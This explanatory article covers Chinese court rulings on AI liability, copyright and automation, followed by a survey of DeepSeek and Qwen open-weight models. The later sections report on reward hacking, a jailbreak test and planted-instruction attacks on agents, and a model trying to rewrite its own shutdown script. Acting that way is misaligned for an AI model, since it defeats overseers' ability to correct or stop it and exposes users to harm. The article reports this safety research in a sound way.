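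Liang would probably have lost in Europe as well, because the rules there cover injury and damage to property or data, while Liang complained of a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking facts. Liang would have lost in Hangzhou with or without strict liability, which removes the need to prove fault but still requires a claimant to show harm. The court found no evidence of actual loss and no sign that the wrong answer had affected Liang's decision about where to apply. The distinction between a service and a product, which has attracted the most attention, therefore made no difference to the outcome, and no one yet knows how firmly the court would hold to its position if a claimant had been seriously injured.

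### What a careful provider has to do

The court divided the duty of care into three parts. The strictest requires the provider to screen out content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads this as a duty to achieve a result, meaning that the provider is at fault if the illegal content appears.

The law requires providers to improve the accuracy of AI answers but not to guarantee it. Providers must prominently warn users that answers may be wrong, and when a user's safety or property is at stake, they must give a warning at that point in the conversation. The company in Liang's case had placed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen.

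The provider must also use the industry's standard accuracy measures. The company did so, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. It had also completed the security assessment and registration that national rules require. The court did not expect it to check every answer, because current technology cannot do that for a chatbot that takes questions on any subject.

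According to CTILS, the measure of reliability here is the market average. A judge can apply this standard by comparing a company with its competitors. But if every developer neglects the same precaution, none of them falls below the average. The court partly addresses this problem by treating the duty as one that changes as the technology develops, so measures that were good enough in 2025 may not protect a company a few years later.

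### When more than money is at stake

The court said that it would expect more of AI services for health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship, but it has not yet had to apply this higher standard. If a chatbot sold for medical advice told someone to take a dangerous dose, the case would involve health, a right that Chinese law protects directly. Liang, by contrast, claimed a purely economic loss, and causing such a loss is unlawful only if the provider breached a duty. In the medical case, a line at the bottom of the screen would hardly be an adequate warning, and average accuracy would not be enough either.

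The patient would still have to prove fault, though, and the company holds most of the evidence about how it tested its model. The cause of the harm may be even harder to prove with a companionship chatbot, since the harm could build up over months of conversation in someone who was already unwell. CTILS considers it an open question what precautions providers owe to children, the elderly and mentally vulnerable users.

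In a case from Nanjing, about 250 km away, the court found Baidu at fault for false AI answers in its search engine. Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer there, discovered in September 2024 that the search engine was displaying a claim that Li had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of Li in a lawyer's robe. Li sent Baidu a legal letter and complained repeatedly through hotlines, but the claim never fully disappeared. Baidu argued that hallucinations are unforeseeable and that the law should treat technology as neutral. It lost at trial and on appeal, Legal Daily reported in June 2026. The court ordered a written apology but no damages, reasoning that the technology was young and Baidu had taken some remedial steps. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan for lost income alone.

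The two rulings are compatible. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the Nanjing decision as stopping short of strict liability, so both courts asked whether the provider had taken enough care. Baidu had been told about the error many times, and a false criminal conviction is an obvious risk to guard against. Li's reputation was also at stake, and warnings can make users more sceptical but do little to protect the person an answer is about.

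On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes to courts throughout China. Article 3 makes fault the standard unless a statute sets a stricter one, the same position the Hangzhou Internet Court had taken nine months earlier. According to People's Court Daily, the Hangzhou and Baidu cases had both attracted wide public attention before the guidance came out. The guidance has separate provisions on AI products, so it still matters whether an AI system is a service or a product. A robot that injures someone may well count as a product, unlike a chatbot.

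Article 7 covers AI output that damages someone's reputation or privacy. The provider is liable if the victim notifies it with initial evidence and proof of identity and it fails to act in time. According to CCTV News, the head of the court's research office explained that providers cannot predict and check everything their systems generate but can act once someone complains. A provider that ignores an obvious violation may be liable even without notice.

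China borrowed this rule from its law on websites, and it fits chatbots less well. The victim of a defamatory post can find it and the website can delete it, but a chatbot may give the same false answer to a thousand users separately without the victim knowing, and there is no single page to take down.

### Ultraman

In copyright cases, courts must also divide responsibility between a platform and its users. The defendant in one Hangzhou case was an image-generation platform whose users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a giant superhero from a Japanese television series, and used the platform's tools to train models that drew him. They did this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large model unchanged and trains a small add-on to steer its output towards a particular character or style. Other users could then apply the add-on to make their own Ultraman pictures.

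The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024 that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement. According to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the court reasoned that the platform should have known about the infringement and had not taken the necessary measures to stop it. The court ordered it to delete the pictures and the add-on models, to prevent further infringement, and to pay 30,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Intermediate Court upheld the ruling on 30 December 2024.

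In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court had decided another Ultraman case differently. A user only had to type a request containing Ultraman's name, and the platform's service produced the picture. The court found that the platform itself had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character, and awarded 10,000 yuan. The different findings make sense because the Guangzhou platform supplied the pictures, while the Hangzhou platform supplied tools to people who brought their own pictures. Both awards were small, so the orders to block and delete probably mattered more to the companies.

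A platform that supplies the tools for infringement is not always liable. In November 2025 a district court in Shanghai ruled on a case in which a user had trained a LoRA model of Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series, on a platform. The court held the user liable but not the platform, which had taken reasonable care. A platform's liability therefore depends a good deal on what it does to prevent infringement, and one that makes no effort may be held liable for what its users do.

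Similarly, the Supreme People's Court's guidance advises judges to match responsibility to each party's control, considering who supplied the training data, what precautions the company took and how much it earned. The guidance also makes it easier for copyright owners to prove infringement. According to China Youth Daily, an owner has to show that the AI system generated the content and that it closely resembles the original work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how the model works. Because opinion was so divided, the court left open whether AI output can have copyright and whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission.

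### A virtual performer, fake reviews and a face scan

In 2023 the Hangzhou Internet Court heard a dispute over Ada, a digital character with a human appearance. A Hangzhou company had reposted videos of Ada under its own branding to advertise courses. The court held that Ada could not be an author or a performer. Cameras and sensors had captured her movements from an actress, and the rights in the performance belonged to the company that employed the actress and created Ada. The Hangzhou company had to pay 120,000 yuan, and the Intermediate Court upheld the decision on appeal. Liang later lost on the same principle, that a digital character has no legal rights or duties, so the court looks for the people and companies behind it.

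Two AI service providers used their systems to mass-produce posts praising products on a large social media platform, as if real customers had written them. The Hangzhou Intermediate Court treated this as unfair competition and ordered them to pay the platform 100,000 yuan, according to Jiang (2026), *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*, which relies on the court's own WeChat post. The payment went to the platform, although the posts deceived shoppers. Responsibility was easy to assign because these companies, unlike the provider in Liang's case, could hardly say that the output had surprised them.

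The oldest of these disputes began in 2019, when the law lecturer Guo Bing sued a wildlife park. Guo had bought an annual pass that used fingerprints for entry. The park then switched to facial recognition and told pass holders to register their faces. In November 2020 a district court in Hangzhou awarded Guo 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data, including the photograph it had taken when it issued the pass. In April 2021 the Intermediate Court ordered the park to delete his fingerprints too. It said the park had gone beyond the photograph's original purpose by planning to use it for facial recognition.

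But the courts refused to declare the park's entry rules invalid, the part of the case that could have helped other visitors. The park only had to stop using Guo's data. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, later strengthened the legal basis for requiring a specific purpose and separate consent for sensitive data.

### Replacing a worker with AI

In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate Court publicised a dispute between a technology company and a worker surnamed Zhou. This case, too, is known mainly from the court's summary. Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the quality of language models' answers. The company decided that AI could take over the work and offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company dismissed him.

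The company relied on Article 40 of China's Labour Contract Law, which allows a dismissal, with notice and severance pay, when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the employment contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on a new one. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful. It held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, made to improve efficiency, and that it neither counted as such a change nor made Zhou's contract impossible to carry out. The court also held that an offer that cut his pay by 40% was not a reasonable attempt to find him other work.

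The first of these reasons is not clear-cut, because official guidance from 1994 gives a company's relocation or merger as examples of a major change, and companies choose those too. The better argument is that a relocation can leave a worker with no workplace, while a company that buys software still has its offices, business and customers, and would just prefer to pay less for the work. If any cheaper method counted as a major change, employers could use Article 40 to pass the risk of almost every new technology on to their staff.

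Companies in Hangzhou may still automate jobs. They can retrain workers, offer them comparable positions or negotiate their departure, and the law has a separate procedure for layoffs at firms in serious difficulty. An employer that skips these steps risks paying double the normal severance or having to take the worker back.

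## DeepSeek, Qwen and the argument over open-weight models

The company in the chatbot case could warn users and filter answers because its model ran on its own servers. DeepSeek and Alibaba also let people download their models, and a developer has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer.

### What "open-weight" means

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run. Open-source software gives users more, because they can read, change and rebuild any part of the code its programmers wrote. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, or work out from them everything it was trained on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, therefore also expects an open-source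 AI system to come with its code and detailed information about its training data. DeepSeek publishes weights and long technical papers but not its training data.

DeepSeek releases its recent models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial. Alibaba wrote its own commercial licence for Qwen3.8, according to 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*.

DeepSeek's app and website, by contrast, run the model on the company's servers. Everything a user types goes there, and the company can filter the answers or change the model at any time.

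### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and said it performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained R1.

DeepSeek's researchers began with V3 Base, a model that had been trained only to predict text, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct answers, checking mathematics against a known solution and running code on test cases. It also rewarded answers that followed the required format, but it did not score the reasoning.

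Training then made the better answers more likely. The size of the push depended on how an answer's reward *r* compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

A correct answer might earn 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the questions must be ones it gets right only some of the time.

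During training, the first version of the model, R1-Zero, improved its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, with more checking and more alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how to do this. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the team added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and further training on writing and general questions.

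For those general questions, the team used other models to score helpfulness and safety. This risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. To limit that risk, the team used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. The method is therefore most reliable where a program can check the answer, and Guo and colleagues say tasks such as writing remain an open challenge.

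### What the training costs leave out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip use at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training of V3 but excludes earlier research and trial runs, salaries, and the price of buying the 2,048 chips.

DeepSeek later reported that training R1 cost $294,000. This covers only the additional training, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

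*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, shows how quickly the cost of the excluded work adds up. To choose one setting for one stage of training, the institute tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that search would cost about $74,000, a quarter of the figure for R1. DeepSeek's numbers are useful for estimating the cost of repeating a known recipe, but much less so for estimating the cost of finding one.

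Nvidia's shares still fell 17% on 27 January 2025, wiping out almost $600 billion of market value. Investors feared that cheaper models would threaten the leading AI companies, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The V3 figure had been public for a month by then.

### DeepSeek since R1

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token (a word or part of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed to run a very large model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro can process a million tokens at once, and at that length it needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2. The company estimated that the model's reasoning was about three to six months behind that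 of the best closed models.

The company has since taken money from outside investors and released V4.1-Flash, a smaller model, in September. An updated version came out in October and was the most-used model the following week on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. OpenRouter's users pay by the token, so its rankings favour cheap models.

### Qwen and Alibaba's chips

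Alibaba's Qwen is a much larger family. By January 2026 it included nearly 400 open models, according to *From labs to everyday life* on the city's website. Such counts usually include every size and variant. Alibaba also built Qwen into a consumer app, which can shop on Taobao and book trips through Fliggy. Lin Junyang, the technical lead behind the open models, left in March 2026 and later founded a start-up.

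Alibaba went on to open its largest model, called Max. It had long published its small and medium-sized models, but Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max were available only through its own services. Late on 12 August 2026 it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open Max model, as 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reports. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. The hosted version has features that the download lacks. In December Alibaba also opened the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B.

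When Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July, it called the model second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026) points out in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model* that the company had published no test results. Alibaba's later results showed scores comparable to Fable 5's. On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Qwen3.8-Max became the top Chinese model for text but ranked behind several Anthropic models, according to *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). It ranked second for images.

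American export controls help explain why Alibaba designs its own chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits, but Washington banned its sale to China in 2023. Chinese developers must use older stock, the chips Washington still permits, and Chinese designs. T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, unveiled the Zhenwu V900 in September 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the most powerful AI chip in China and three times as fast as its predecessor, the M890 (Chan, 2026, *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*). Neither claim is a comparison with Nvidia's best chips. Each V900 has 216 gigabytes of memory, and T-Head says that more than 1,000 can work as one system (Wu, 2026, *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*). Linking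 many chips can make up for weaker ones, but it takes more electricity and equipment.

### Can users keep their data to themselves?

One argument for open weights is that they let people use a Chinese model without sending data to China. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' personal information to China without their consent. A company that runs the weights on its own machines avoids such transfers.

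Running the largest models yourself takes powerful hardware, however. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max takes up 2.4 terabytes, so just holding it in memory would require at least 12 V900 chips. Most users of the largest models will therefore rent them from a hosting company and have to trust that company instead. Smaller models can run on a laptop, including some of the compact versions of R1, which DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

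The objection is that the same privacy protects people who misuse the model. DeepSeek cannot see what they ask, and its filters run only on its own servers. Guo and colleagues rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior only with DeepSeek's risk control system added. They also acknowledge that further training can weaken the protections inside a public model. DeepSeek can fix a flaw in its app the day it finds it, but it cannot recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

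The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, tested this in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, running DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. The tests included a common jailbreak, which words a request to get around a model's safety training. With it, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

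These differences are large, but the comparison was not quite equal. The closed American models were available only as hosted services, so their companies' filters may have contributed to the 8%. The centre also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. DeepSeek has since replaced all three models.

A test by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, gives a better idea of how much filters matter, because it ran the same DeepSeek model with and without the provider's safeguards. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without them and 12% with them. So the safeguards prevented most of the attempts, but people who download the weights do not get those safeguards.

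### Can users inspect and change the model?

Researchers can run any experiment they like on an open-weight model, which they cannot do with a closed one, but having the weights does not mean they know what is in the model. Chinese rules require public chatbots to avoid politically forbidden content, and DeepSeek's app sometimes deletes an answer after starting to write it. A filter on the server does this, and downloaded copies of the model do not include it. Some of the restrictions are in the weights, though, and remain in those copies.

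In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike tested R1's weights without the app. R1 refused 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. When it wrote code for other users and topics that Beijing considers sensitive, it was up to 50% more likely to leave serious security flaws. CrowdStrike sells security products and tested an old model, but a server filter cannot explain the refusals.

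Openness also provides a remedy. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions about topics censored in China, and published the result. If R1 had been a closed model, only DeepSeek could have done this. But retraining works best on faults that someone has already found, and a refusal is much easier to notice than slightly worse code.

### Do open models save money?

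In China, Alibaba charges 12 yuan (about $1.70) per million input tokens for Qwen3.8 and 36 yuan per million output tokens. Its international prices are 40% of those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for input and 24% for output, according to *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026). Open weights help keep prices down, because any hosting company can offer the same model for less. But a low price per token does not guarantee a low price per task. The American centre found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

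Companies that save money by using Chinese open-weight models may also find them hard to replace. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

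How long removal takes will depend on how a company uses the model. A company that sends questions to a rented model can switch suppliers fairly easily, while one that has retrained the weights on its own data has to repeat that work and test everything again. Relying on a closed model is also risky, because the supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. Nobody can take away a downloaded copy of Qwen, but Alibaba could stop publishing new versions.

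The Chinese government could also intervene. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier AI models abroad. The draft would automatically approve open-source technology (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*), but it would give the ministry a system it could tighten later.

### What governments have banned

Most bans apply to DeepSeek's app or to official devices. In Italy, the privacy regulator told DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 to block access to the chatbot there, because the company had not resolved its concerns about personal data. A few days later Australia told government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app that February. None of these orders stopped private companies from running the models' weights.

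American rules go further. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to exclude AI developed by DeepSeek, with exceptions for research and some security work. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting both the company and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert say it is unclear how the order applies to models that others have retrained from DeepSeek's weights or trained on DeepSeek's answers. The privacy argument for the early bans does not justify restricting weights that run on an American server, so rules like these have to be justified by other risks, such as hidden flaws or dependence.

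### What the two companies have promised

In December 2024 DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about the results. The commitments did not include criteria for when a company should withhold a model's weights.

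DeepSeek addressed that question on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its risk policy. Before releasing a model, the company will compare it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that it will make a separate judgment in each area. The conditions for publishing weights are:

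| Level | The model's ability in an area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above it, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

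Before DeepSeek releases the weights of any model, it will test the model without its server-side safeguards, because other people will be able to run it that way. Approval to use a model in the app will not count as approval to release its weights.

The policy is an advance, but its levels are relative to what other companies have released. If another company publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can treat a slightly weaker model of its own as L1. This is defensible because a second such model adds less risk than the first, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. The higher levels depend on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of a safety margin.

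The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). 刘 doubts that voluntary promises of this kind will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Outsiders will at least be able to check DeepSeek's promise that future releases will come with a statement of the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing.

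Alibaba publishes technical reports on many of its models. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight models that label requests and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Anyone running Qwen can use it to replace some of the missing server filters, but doesn't have to. Alibaba does not seem to have published a policy like DeepSeek's on when it would withhold a model's weights.
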